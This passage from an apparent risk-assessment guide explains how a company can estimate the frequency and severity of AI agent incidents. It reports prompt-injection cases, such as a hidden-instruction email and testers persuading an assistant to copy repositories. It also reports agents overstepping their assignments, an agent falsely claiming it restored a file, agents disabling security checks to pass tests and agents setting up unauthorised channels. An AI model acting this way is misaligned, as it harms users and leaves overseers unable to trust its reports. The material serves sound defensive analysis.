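The company could restrict the comparison to firms with similar permissions, but threat A has only two incidents, so little data would remain. Or it can keep the whole pool and give it less weight. If it counts each pool task as a tenth of one of its own, the distribution for threat A becomes Gamma(0.25, 2) instead of Gamma(2.5, 20). The mean is still 0.125, but the company's own experience matters more. One leak in its own year would raise the estimate to 0.52 per million, compared with 0.17 with the pool at full weight. No formula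 gives this fraction, so the team has to choose it and write down why.

### New attackers and new models

Attackers can make a rate out of date within weeks. If someone publishes a reliable way to hide instructions from email filters, threat A may immediately become common, even if there were only two incidents last year. No one is trying to cause threat B, so its rate is steadier, but a new model can suddenly raise or lower it. The company can give recent months more weight, but the estimate then rests on fewer incidents.

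Trout and colleagues examined whether AI causes fewer incidents per unit of use as it improves. They built an incident index for 2023 to 2025 from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. They built a usage index from user numbers, messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the period.

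The fall does not depend on any single source. When any one source is left out, the 2025 ratio is between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. The ratio also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two sources. It rose in the version without the incident database and the lawsuits, partly because the remaining company disclosures have gaps in 2023.

But biases in the sources could account for some of the fall:

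- **Incident database.** Journalists may lose interest in AI failures as they become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater public attention to AI, and this would make the ratio fall even if the systems had not improved.
- **Company disclosures.** These include banned accounts and content that the companies removed, so they mix harm with prevented harm. A company that invests more in detection also reports more violations.
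- **Lawsuits.** The number of suits depends on the legal market as well as on the harm done.
- **Text processed.** Models that reason at length process far more text for a small gain in performance, and Google's figures include the AI built into its ordinary searches. Usage therefore appears to grow faster than it does.

In the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and its users' daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions to messages fell by only about 12%. The analysis also comes from a firm in the AI insurance business, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although the company calls the result directional and warns that three yearly data points cannot establish a trend.

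The invented company should not cut its estimates by 80% on this evidence, because most of the usage data concern consumers talking to chatbots and the incidents do not match the company's four threats. But it can record which model version was running in each incident and recalculate its rates after every major change.

### Incidents that come in clusters

The Poisson model assumes that one incident does not make another more likely, which is often false for agents. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models an AI's error rate on a long project as jumping after each error and then gradually returning towards its baseline. For example, an agent that misunderstands how a project is set up may take several wrong actions.

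Incidents can be strongly clustered, as a safety experiment by Jiang and Colditz shows. They gave 200 agents the same 18 tasks and recorded when an agent went beyond its assignment, for example by opening files outside its folder. This happened in 18% of task attempts. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk, about 97% of the agents would have done it at least once, but only 36% did, in about nine tasks each. The agents ran in a test environment, so the 18% doesn't indicate how often deployed agents misbehave, but the clustering is a reason not to treat all agents and tasks as alike.

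Clustering affects how likely the company is to have an incident. If the pool's 40 incidents of threat D came from ten separate faults, each of which caused four incidents at one firm, the company would still expect an average of 0.8 incidents a year. But its chance of having any would drop from 55% to 18%, and a year with incidents would usually bring four at once. The 95% interval for the rate would also widen, from 1.45 to 2.69 per million to about 1.0 to 3.5. The company can check for clustering using the cause numbers in its record.

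Incidents can also cluster across firms. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could hit many firms in the pool in the same week. A hundred firms that all rent the same model therefore provide less than a hundred firms' worth of independent evidence.

### Ratings made without counts

A company with no pool to join can still rate likelihood. Van hamme and colleagues, who assessed the OpenClaw assistant, use two lookup tables. The assessor first compares the attacker's capability with the skill the attack requires, which gives the "capability fit".

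| Attacker's capability | Low skill required | Moderate skill required | High skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | High | High | High |
| **Moderate** | High | High | Moderate |
| **Low** | High | Moderate | Low |

The assessor then judges how likely the attack is to succeed against the existing controls and combines this judgement with the capability fit.

| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance of success | High chance of success |
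|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Moderate | High | High |
| **Moderate** | Low | Moderate | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Moderate |

Van hamme and colleagues apply the tables to the malicious support email, their version of threat A. The customer has little technical capability, but the attack needs little skill, so the fit is high. The chance of success is also high because the agent has to read the email. In the table, these two ratings give a high likelihood that the customer can manipulate the agent.

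To steal anything, the customer must also get the data out. When there are several ways to do this, the assessor uses the one with the highest likelihood. Cutting off network access for the agent's shell does not lower the rating, because the agent can still send the data by email. The likelihood drops to low only if the agent can email only approved addresses and a filter removes suspicious links from its replies. The attack requires both manipulating the agent and getting the data out, so the assessor gives the whole scenario the lower of the two ratings.

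Accidents involve no attacker, so the assessor directly judges how likely the model is to make the mistake. Van hamme and colleagues rated that likelihood as moderate for the faulty database update.

With this method, an assessor can immediately see which control would change the rating. But "high" has no number or time period, so Threat A could be rated high even though the pool's figures suggest one leak in 25 years. The two results are compatible because Van hamme and colleagues consider only attackers with a credible motive and a way in, and then ask how far they would get. The pool's count also depends on how often anyone tries.

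Ratings in words also combine poorly. If ten independent routes each lead to 0.04 leaks a year, together they lead to 0.4, but ten routes rated moderate are still rated moderate together. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. It can also overestimate risk. An attack that needs two independent steps, each of which succeeds half the time, succeeds only a quarter of the time, but taking the lower of two equal ratings leaves the rating unchanged.

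### Benchmarks and surveys

A benchmark, or standard set of tests, typically reports an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Because the testers supply the attacks, this percentage doesn't measure how often attacks occur in ordinary use, though it can look like a likelihood. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) published 10,796 recorded runs of an NVIDIA research assistant, of which only 400 were benign.

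To estimate the likelihood of a leak, the company would have to multiply the success rate by the number of attacks that reach its assistant. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports 33,814 test runs with a planted injection. The agent read the injection in 53.4% of them. The injection took effect in 20.4% of those runs, and the same behaviour occurred in only 0.2% of the runs in which the agent had not read it. If the invented company's assistant were equally vulnerable and read one malicious email in every 2 million tasks, it would leak data about 0.1 times per million tasks, the same as the pool's raw rate. With ten times as many malicious emails, it would leak ten times as often, although its benchmark result would be the same.

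Tests are more directly useful for accidents, which don't require an attacker. Trout and colleagues recommend testing an agent on realistic versions of its own work until insurers have enough claims data. Such tests evaluate the current system rather than last year's, but they cannot easily measure rare failures. By the rule of three, the company would need to run 2.5 million test tasks without a destructive action to show that its rate for threat B is below the pool's 1.2 per million.

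In a ServiceNow survey reported by ITPro, 88% of UK firms had an agent-related security incident in the past year. A firm with one incident counts the same as a firm with fifty, so this figure doesn't give the number of incidents. If all firms faced the same Poisson rate, 88% would correspond to about 2.1 incidents per firm per year. The rate per agent would still depend on how many agents each firm runs. More than half run between 100 and 999, and 38% run at least 1,000. An average of 2.1 incidents would mean about one a year for every 50 agents at a firm with 100 agents, and one for every 500 at a firm with 1,000.

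The article also does not define "incident" or give the number of people polled. It mentions another survey, by the security firm Salt Labs, in which nearly half of respondents had seen an agent do something unintended or unauthorised. The invented company cannot tell how many incidents in either survey were leaks, deletions, malicious packages or runaway bills, so neither percentage can replace a rate in its table.

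## Allowing for incidents that are never reported

The pool's rates include only the incidents that its firms reported. Some firms will have had leaks they never noticed, and others will have noticed leaks but didn't report them. If every kind of incident went unreported equally often, all four rates would be too low, but the company could still trust their order. However, a firm is much more likely to miss an email sent to the wrong person than an enormous bill, so the order may be wrong too.

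To correct a count, the company divides it by the reporting probability, which is the chance that an incident of that kind ends up in the record. If firms report one leak in ten, two reported leaks suggest that twenty occurred. The company has to find out or guess this probability.

### Six filters between an incident and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, record it and disclose it. The report must then reach the database, and the event must fall within the database's scope. In an invented example, the email assistant at one firm in the pool follows instructions hidden in an attachment and sends a customer file to a stranger. Each filter could keep this leak out of the database.

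The firm may never detect the leak, because the original file stays where it was and nothing breaks. ITPro reports that in the ServiceNow poll, only 31% of security leaders could monitor their agents in real time, and 24% had found unregistered agents running. AI developers miss incidents too. According to TechRadar, Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police.

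Even if a customer complains and the firm discovers the leak, it must still trace the leak to the assistant. An agent often acts with the permissions of the person it works for, as Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) explains, so the mail log may show only an employee's name. A company can also know that an agent was responsible but file the event under another category. In Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a vendor describes agents at OpenAI that set up a lasting communication channel without permission. OpenAI first classed this as model misalignment rather than a security incident, so outsiders learned of it only when researchers published their findings.

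The firm needs the attachment to record the leak as threat A. If someone has deleted it, the firm may know that a file leaked but not why. Evidence outside the firm is even easier to lose. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* points out that a web page with hidden instructions may change or disappear before investigators see it.

The firm must then choose to disclose the leak, and companies seldom do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 publicly known AI incidents with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees companies that sell shares to the public. The companies involved had reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that developers and deployers also seldom respond to incidents listed in the AI Incident Database. Its editors began to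 collect official responses in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Both studies show that public records depend heavily on journalists, researchers and victims, but they cannot show how many incidents stayed secret, because they started from incidents that were already public.

A database can also miss a published report. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, and 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 it had received when Mengesha and colleagues checked. Most of them submit articles they happen to read, so they could easily miss an incident reported only in a small local newspaper.

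Finally, the leak may fall outside the database's scope. A list of "control incidents", as NIST, NSA and CISA define them, would exclude it because an attacker gave the instruction.

An incident must pass all six filters to enter the record, so modest losses at each one compound into a large loss. If every filter stopped 30% of the incidents that reached it, only about 12% would enter the record. The company's own log has fewer filters because nobody has to publish anything, but the company must still detect, attribute and record each incident.

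Mengesha and colleagues expect public databases to include sudden, dramatic failures that affect well-resourced, English-speaking victims, but to miss slow or diffuse harm, especially where victims are poor or live in places that get little media coverage.

### Equal and unequal under-reporting

If incidents occur at a rate of λ per million tasks and firms report each with probability p, the pool will on average report λpt incidents in t million tasks. The estimate of the true rate after n reports is therefore

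λ = n / (pt)

When p is the same for every threat, it cancels out of any comparison between them. If firms reported half of all incidents, the pool's true counts for threats A to D would be 4, 48, 12 and 80 instead of 2, 24, 6 and 40. Runaway spending (D) would still be 20 times as frequent as leaks through prompt injection (A).

The company's team thinks the threats are unlikely to be reported at equal rates, so it assumes a different probability of reporting for each. Leaks get 0.1 because they show no obvious sign. Destructive actions (B) get 0.6 because someone usually notices that data is gone but may prefer not to admit the loss. Malicious packages (C) get 0.3 because they can run unnoticed and may look like ordinary malware. Runaway spending gets 0.8 because it always shows up on a bill. These probabilities, like the counts, are invented.

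| Threat | Reported incidents in the pool | Assumed reporting probability | Corrected count | Corrected rate per million tasks | Company's expected incidents a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaks through prompt injection | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 33% |
| B: destructive action | 24 | 0.6 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 55% |
| C: malicious tool or package | 6 | 0.3 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 33% |
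| D: runaway spending | 40 | 0.8 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 63% |

The correction changes the estimate for threat A most. The company can expect a leak about every two and a half years instead of every 25. In the reported counts, leaks were a third as frequent as malicious packages, but the corrected counts are equal. If firms reported only 8% of leaks instead of 10%, the corrected counts would show leaks as more common than malicious packages.

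A count of zero also needs correcting for unreported incidents. If each leak has a 0.1 probability of being reported, the rule of three's upper limit for a pool with no reported leaks rises from 0.15 to 1.5 leaks per million tasks.

Unequal reporting can also distort comparisons between firms. Mengesha and colleagues found an example in Verizon's annual data breach report, which distinguishes security incidents from confirmed breaches, the incidents in which data got out. In the 2025 edition, 28% of recorded financial-sector incidents were breaches (927 of 3,336). Among financial firms with at least 1,000 employees, the share was about 87%, and a year later it was 96%. Mengesha and colleagues think these larger firms probably handle failed attacks themselves and call in the outside investigators who supply Verizon's data mainly after a breach. This seems more plausible than the firms losing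 data in almost every attack.

The study of SEC filings suggests that companies also acknowledge some kinds of risk much more readily than others. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the filings named the type of risk behind each incident, either beforehand or soon afterwards. The filings did so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies that supplied the AI system warned of the risk in advance in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed it. A general warning is not an incident report, so the company cannot use these percentages as reporting probabilities. But they are a reason to doubt that it is safe to assume by default that all incidents are equally likely to be reported.

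Comparisons over time are safer, as long as reporting habits stay the same. Mengesha and colleagues note that a stable bias cancels out between two periods if the method of measurement does not change. If the pool's firms reported 10% of leaks both last year and this year, a doubling of reported leaks would suggest a doubling of actual ones. If they had bought better monitoring in the meantime and now reported 20%, the same doubling would mean that the number of actual leaks had not changed.

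### Finding a reporting probability

A team can sometimes estimate a reporting probability by comparing the record with an independent total. Mengesha and colleagues did this, in effect, for harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm. They estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in the United States in 2025, using OpenAI's published figures on how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent and how well its models respond. The AI Incident Database had entries for six individual cases that year, along with safety tests and articles about the general pattern. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the database recorded almost none of these conversations as individual cases.

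Few developers publish such figures about agents, so a company may have to run its own test. Suppose the invented company has its email assistant send 20 dummy files to an outside address without warning the security staff, who notice five of them. The estimated chance of detection is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 49%. If firms correctly identify, record and report 40% of the leaks they notice, the reporting probability is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. However, the test covers only one company, and other firms in the pool may be better or worse at noticing leaks.

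Surveys can give a misleading estimate of how many incidents go unreported. Manifold Security, which sells security software for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The ledger contained 59 incidents on 30 October 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, 95% said that an agent or other autonomous system had played a part in an insider incident at their company in the past year, which implies at least 570 incidents. Comparing the two figures would suggest that no more than about a tenth of incidents became public, but only if the survey and the ledger counted the same kind of incident.

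But the two figures measure different things. As Help Net Security points out, the 95% figure covers any linked incident, however minor. It also covers autonomous systems other than AI agents, while Manifold's ledger includes only harmful actions by agents. The comparison supports the view that most incidents stay private, but it gives no usable reporting probability for threats A to D.

### Ranges instead of single guesses

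Without good measurements, the team should replace each assumed probability with a range. Suppose it can agree only that firms report between 5% and 50% of leaks. The pool's two reported leaks represent between 4 and 40 leaks in total, or 0.2 to 2.0 per million tasks. If firms report between 40% and 80% of destructive actions, the 24 reports represent between 30 and 60 incidents in total, or 1.5 to 3.0 per million tasks. The two ranges overlap between 1.5 and 2.0, so the team can't tell whether threat A or threat B is more frequent.

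Statisticians call this approach partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range instead of a single value. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends applying the economist Charles Manski's work on such bounds to incident databases.

The team can also calculate how low A's reporting probability would have to be for A to be more frequent than B. The pool reported 12 times as many destructive actions (B) as leaks (A), so A's reporting probability would have to be less than a twelfth of B's. B's is at most 0.8, so A's would have to be below about 0.067, or one in 15. The team can ask people who investigate leaks whether firms report fewer than one in 15 of them. If the investigators are confident that firms report more than that, B is the more frequent threat.

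This calculation ignores chance variation in the pool's counts. The 95% interval for the reported rate of threat A ran from 0.02 to 0.32 per million. Dividing the lower end by 0.5 and the upper end by 0.05 gives a range of about 0.04 to 6.4 per million. For threat B, the same method gives about 1.0 to 4.4 per million, which lies entirely within the range for A. These ranges combine the least favourable values at each end, so they are more cautious than an ordinary 95% interval.

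Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when the range that experts consider plausible spans more than a factor of 100. The highest value for threat A is about 150 times the lowest, so someone following this advice strictly might leave its frequency blank. But the company has to decide how well to protect its email assistant, so it keeps 0.4 leaks a year as a working figure and writes the range of 0.02 to 2.6 beside it.

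### Estimating what two lists both missed

When two lists cover the same kind of incident, their overlap can be used to estimate how many incidents are on neither. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from the study of wild animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches a second batch and counts what share are marked. That share indicates how much of the population she caught the first time. Epidemiologists use the same method to correct counts of disease.

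Suppose one list contains 30 leaks, another contains 20, and six leaks are on both. The first list has six of the second list's 20 leaks, or 30%. If it has 30% of all leaks, there must be 100 in total. For lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents that share m, the formula is

N = n₁n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 6 = 100

The lists contain 44 different leaks between them, so an estimated 56 are on neither. This estimate is rough because the lists share only six leaks. A standard adjustment for small samples lowers the estimated total from 100 leaks to 92, with a 95% interval of roughly 46 to 138.

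The method assumes that the lists are independent, so that a leak on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists compiled from the news, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, usually break this assumption, because a leak that makes headlines will probably be on both and one that no journalist hears about will be on neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the lists of 30 and 20 shared 15 leaks because famous cases were more likely to be on both, the formula would give a total of 40, only five more than the 35 leaks already known.

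Even if each database were a random sample of the leaks in the news, the estimate of 100 would cover only leaks that the press had reported. If the press had missed half of all leaks, the true total would be 200, and comparing the two lists would not show that any were missing.

Missed matches shift the estimate in the opposite direction. If the two lists describe three of the six shared leaks so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap appears to be three and the estimate doubles to 200.

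The invented company can choose lists that are more nearly independent. One could come from a review of its outgoing email and the other from complaints by customers and business partners. The security staff would have to review the email before seeing the complaints, because a complaint would lead them straight to the leak and make the two lists overlap too much.

### Incidents that are not public yet

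Some incidents are missing from the record only because they are recent. IT Brew reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days for the incidents in Manifold's ledger, which covers July 2025 to September 2026.

A median alone does not show how many of the latest incidents are still secret, so the team needs an assumption about how delays vary. The simplest is an exponential distribution, in which an undisclosed incident has the same chance of becoming public every day. With a median of 70 days, the share of incidents that are public after t days is 1 − 2^(−t/70). Half are public after 70 days and three-quarters after 140. The incidents of the last 90 days range from brand new to three months old, so the team averages over the whole period:

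share public = 1 − (1 − 2^(−90/70)) / (90 ln 2 / 70) ≈ 0.34

So only about 34% of the incidents from the last 90 days would be public. The table extends this calculation to a year, assuming that 100 incidents occur every 90 days and all eventually become public.

| When the incidents occurred | Incidents that occurred | Already public |
|---|---|---|
| 271 to 360 days ago | 100 | 95 |
| 181 to 270 days ago | 100 | 89 |
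| 91 to 180 days ago | 100 | 73 |
| In the last 90 days | 100 | 34 |

A plot of the public incidents would show a fall of nearly two-thirds over the year, even though the incident rate never changed. The size of this apparent fall depends on the assumption that disclosure delays are exponentially distributed. If every disclosure took exactly 70 days, only 22% of the incidents from the last 90 days would be public.

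The median also leaves out undisclosed incidents, which companies may disclose years from now or never. An incident from September 2026 could enter the ledger by the end of October only if the company disclosed it quickly, which lowers the median further. The true delay is therefore probably longer, and fewer than 34% of recent incidents may be public.

A team should plot incidents by the date they occurred, because disclosures can cluster. Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days* describes announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute within two weeks in the summer of 2026. A chart by disclosure date would show a surge in those weeks, regardless of when the agents acted.

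Disclosures often lack the details needed to classify an incident. Only 24% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Without the root cause, the team may not be able to tell whether an attacker was involved, and therefore whether a deleted database counts towards threat B.

The company should correct for delay only when it looks at recent months. The reporting probabilities it assumed for the pool's full year already account for incidents that firms reported late or never reported. Correcting the yearly counts for delay as well would make them too high.

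### Entries that should not count

Public lists also contain entries other than the incidents a team wants to count. The Orca AI Incident Archive, an open database of security cases involving agents, had 354 records in September 2026. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that only 138 of them were accidents. The rest were 85 pieces of research, 70 policy items, 46 software weaknesses and 15 threat reports. The archive had confirmed actual harm in 127 cases. If a team assumed that one incident in ten becomes public, it would estimate 3,540 incidents from the whole archive, but 1,270 from the cases with confirmed harm.

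Duplicates are a particular problem in lists that software compiles from the news. The OECD monitor groups articles about the same event over a four-day window, so an article that appears a week later may create a second entry. The monitor also includes general articles about trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

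Press attention makes such errors more likely for some incidents than for others. Among the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined, the number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58. An incident with 58 reports has many more chances to appear twice in an automated list than an incident with one. Over-reporting therefore doesn't cancel out under-reporting, because a list may count a famous incident several times and still miss a hundred unreported leaks.

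Published demonstrations inflate the incident count for threat A in particular, because researchers can easily stage a prompt injection. The team should remove demonstrations, duplicates and irrelevant entries before dividing the count by the reporting probability. If it divided first, each of these entries would count as ten incidents for a threat with a reporting probability of 0.1.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many incidents go unreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower limit for most kinds of harm. This is convincing for self-harm involving chatbots, where the real total may run into millions, but less so for a narrow threat to agents if most of the entries are demonstrations.

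### Who has to report

Mandatory reporting can remove much of this guesswork. In the United States, makers and operators of self-driving cars must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues could therefore take crash counts directly from official records, which show 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They had to estimate only the distance driven, and found that the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

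No comparable duty covers ordinary office agents. The table shows the main AI-specific duties in the European Union and the US states, as Mengesha and colleagues describe them.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of these systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Postponed |
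| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of these models, but not deployers | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | In force |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Takes effect in January 2027 |

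Of the rules in the table, only the EU's rules for high-risk systems could apply to a company that merely uses AI. They cover sensitive areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, so they would not normally cover the invented company's coding agents and email assistant. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

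These duties will add little to the public record. Reports under the EU rules go to authorities that do not have to publish them, and the Californian and New York laws do not require public disclosure either. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports of AI incidents. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary.

If an email assistant leaks personal data, other laws may still require the company to notify a regulator or the people affected, as it would after any other data breach. But a breach report need not mention that an agent sent the data, so a leak under threat A can be counted in official statistics without anyone being able to identify it.

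Near misses are even less likely to become public. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, calls for a common format for reporting near misses across organisations and countries. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, but investigators found no resulting harm. The institute published these figures voluntarily. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards for the tests, so the figures do not indicate how often deployed agents misbehave.

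The company can obtain some of the missing information by contract. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends that companies put notification terms in their agreements with every agent vendor. He also urges companies to publish their own near misses.

The invented pool could require its firms to report incidents within 30 days and have an outside auditor search a random sample of their logs for unreported incidents. If the auditor found ten leaks in the sample and the firms had reported two of them, the measured reporting probability would be 0.2. That figure would be too high if some leaks left no trace in the logs.

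## Rating severity

The invented company can use a corrected count to estimate roughly how often to expect a leak, but one leak might cost $5,000 and another $5 million, so it rates severity separately. It asks what an incident did, or would have done, and to whom. Two raters are less likely to disagree about a bill, a number of customer records or hours of downtime than about whether damage was "serious".

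### Five questions

The company can ask the same five questions about every incident. The table shows the answers for record 31 in the company's log, the invented near miss in which the mail filter stopped the email assistant from sending 200 customer records to a stranger.

| Question | Answer for record 31 |
|---|---|
| Who gets hurt? | 200 customers, and the company, which would have to notify them |
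| How much data or money is involved? | 200 customer records |
| How far do the agent's permissions reach? | The assistant can read every customer record, so a similar email could ask for all of them |
| Can anyone undo the action? | No, because the stranger could keep a copy |
| How long does detection take? | Five hours with the filter's alert, and perhaps months without it |

The incident took two hours of staff time. The company should log this actual loss and the loss it avoided in separate fields. If it rated only actual losses, a threat that its filter usually stops would look harmless, even though the filter could fail.

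The first question matters because some harm never appears in a company's accounts. Trout and colleagues separate damage to a company's own systems, data, operations or reputation from its legal liability to others. But a customer whose leaked details help a fraudster may lose money and never sue, so the company should record how many outsiders an incident hurt as well as what it paid.

### How far permissions reach

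An agent's reach includes whatever it can open with passwords and access tokens stored nearby. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's incident-response business, describes an attack on a software provider that would fall under threat C (malicious tools and packages). The attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, which recommended a poisoned package. The attacker used that package to steal the developer's access tokens and spread a worm, a program that copies itself, across about 100 internal code repositories. The attacker then poisoned one of the company's own packages, and a second employee installed it. A severity rating based on the developer's machine alone would have missed most of the damage.

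A permission can also allow more than it appears to. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was part of an authorised security exercise. The testers gave the assistant a token for their own account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant could copy sensitive repositories to the testers' account without breaking the rule. The test harmed nobody, but it is a reason to check which accounts an agent can reach on an approved site.

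### Undoing the damage, and noticing it

Severity depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. Deleting a file may be only a nuisance if it was backed up the night before, but without a backup it may be a disaster. Nobody can reliably undo a leak. Some payments can be reversed, but no bank can reverse a transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet. In one incident listed in agentrisk (2026), a small hand-kept list, an agent sent $250,000 from such a wallet instead of $4.

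The company should test whether a repair has worked instead of relying on the agent's account of it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a coding agent that changed a configuration file against explicit orders. When the developer objected, the agent falsely reported that it had restored the file. The system would not start, and the developer spent hours on the problem.

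Slow detection makes many losses larger. In another of their cases, an agent set up a $375-a-month database for a 35-megabyte dataset. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for a system that should have cost about $30. A monthly check would have limited the loss to about $400.

When losses build up within minutes, their severity depends more on automatic limits than on how alert the staff are. InfoQ (2026) points out that Amazon's cloud logs a call to an AI model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later, so a company that watches only its spending could find a runaway agent a day late. Even someone watching the log may be too slow to act. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in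 two minutes before an automatic limit slowed them.

Slow detection can also make a reversible action irreversible. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a security vendor's study, lists hidden data corruption separately from deletion. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and notices corrupted records after 60, every backup it still has contains the errors.

### Bands that two people can apply

The answers to the five questions place an incident in one of the invented company's severity bands. If its consequences fall into different bands, the incident goes into the highest one.

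| Band | Total cost to the company | Data | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under $20,000 | No confidential data leaves the company, and staff restore any lost files within a day | No customer notices |
| Moderate | $20,000 to $200,000 | An outsider gets the records of up to 1,000 customers, or staff must rebuild lost files by hand | Customers lose a service for up to a day |
| Serious | Over $200,000, up to $2 million | An outsider gets the records of 1,001 to 100,000 customers, or nobody can recover lost business records | Customers lose a service for up to a week |
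| Critical | Over $2 million | An outsider gets the records of more than 100,000 customers | Customers lose a service for longer than a week, or someone suffers physical harm |

The total cost includes any bill, staff time, legal fees, refunds and lost sales. Under these bands, record 31 would have been rated at least moderate if the filter had failed, because 200 customers' records would have left the company. It could have been critical if the email had asked for the whole customer list and the list was long enough.

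Each company has to set its own severity thresholds, since a loss of $200,000 might close a small shop but barely affect a bank. It should set them before rating any incidents. Otherwise a rater who already considers an incident serious can adjust the thresholds to justify a high rating.

### 547 failures of coding agents

Al Hasan and Biswas show how much a severity figure depends on its scale. They began with 16,586 reports that users had posted on GitHub about 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures and selected 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547. All 547 arose in ordinary work rather than under attack, so the closest match among the company's threats is B (destructive action).

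The severity scale has five points and is partly based on a standard scoring system for software weaknesses. The scale measures the damage and the effort needed to repair it.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | An agent deletes 3,000 lines of working code, or wastes $2,400 on cloud services |
| 4, high | Severe harm that people can repair with extensive work | An agent invents a history of code changes to conceal errors |
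| 3, medium | Silent degradation | An agent gets past failing tests by disabling security checks |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | An agent reorganises code for no good reason |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | An agent formats code inconsistently |

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 of 547 failures critical and 176 high, together nearly 60%. They also recorded that 411 failures degraded a system, 170 lost data, 101 breached security and 48 lost money. Some failures had more than one of these consequences, so the counts overlap.

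The invented company can't apply the 60% to its own bands, because a $2,400 loss is critical on this scale but minor on the company's. The higher rating is reasonable for an individual developer, but a company that used it would be setting its priorities by an individual's budget. The consequence counts are more useful because they don't depend on where the bands begin and end.

The 60% is also a share of reported failures, and people seldom report a mistake they fixed in a minute. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that GitHub reports overrepresent visible, severe failures and probably underrepresent business deployments and problems that organisations settle internally. Their filtering probably added to this bias, since they discarded bugs with no operational impact and favoured well-documented cases.

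Suppose users reported 10% of high or critical failures and 1% of milder ones. The 326 severe reports on GitHub would then represent 3,260 failures and the other 221 would represent 22,100, so only 13% of all failures would be severe. These reporting rates are invented, but with rates like them, 60% of the GitHub reports would be severe even though most failures were milder. Selection may be even stronger in the agentrisk list, where 14 of the 18 incidents are rated critical.

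Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that failures are more severe when an agent has more power to change a system. They rated 65% of failures in bug fixing and 68% of those in setup and configuration as high or critical, while more than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation fell into the lower three bands. The conclusion is plausible, but these figures support it less strongly than they appear to, because close to half of the failures in documentation and optimisation may also have been high or critical, and only 18 failures involved optimisation.

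### An accounting agent with a known bill

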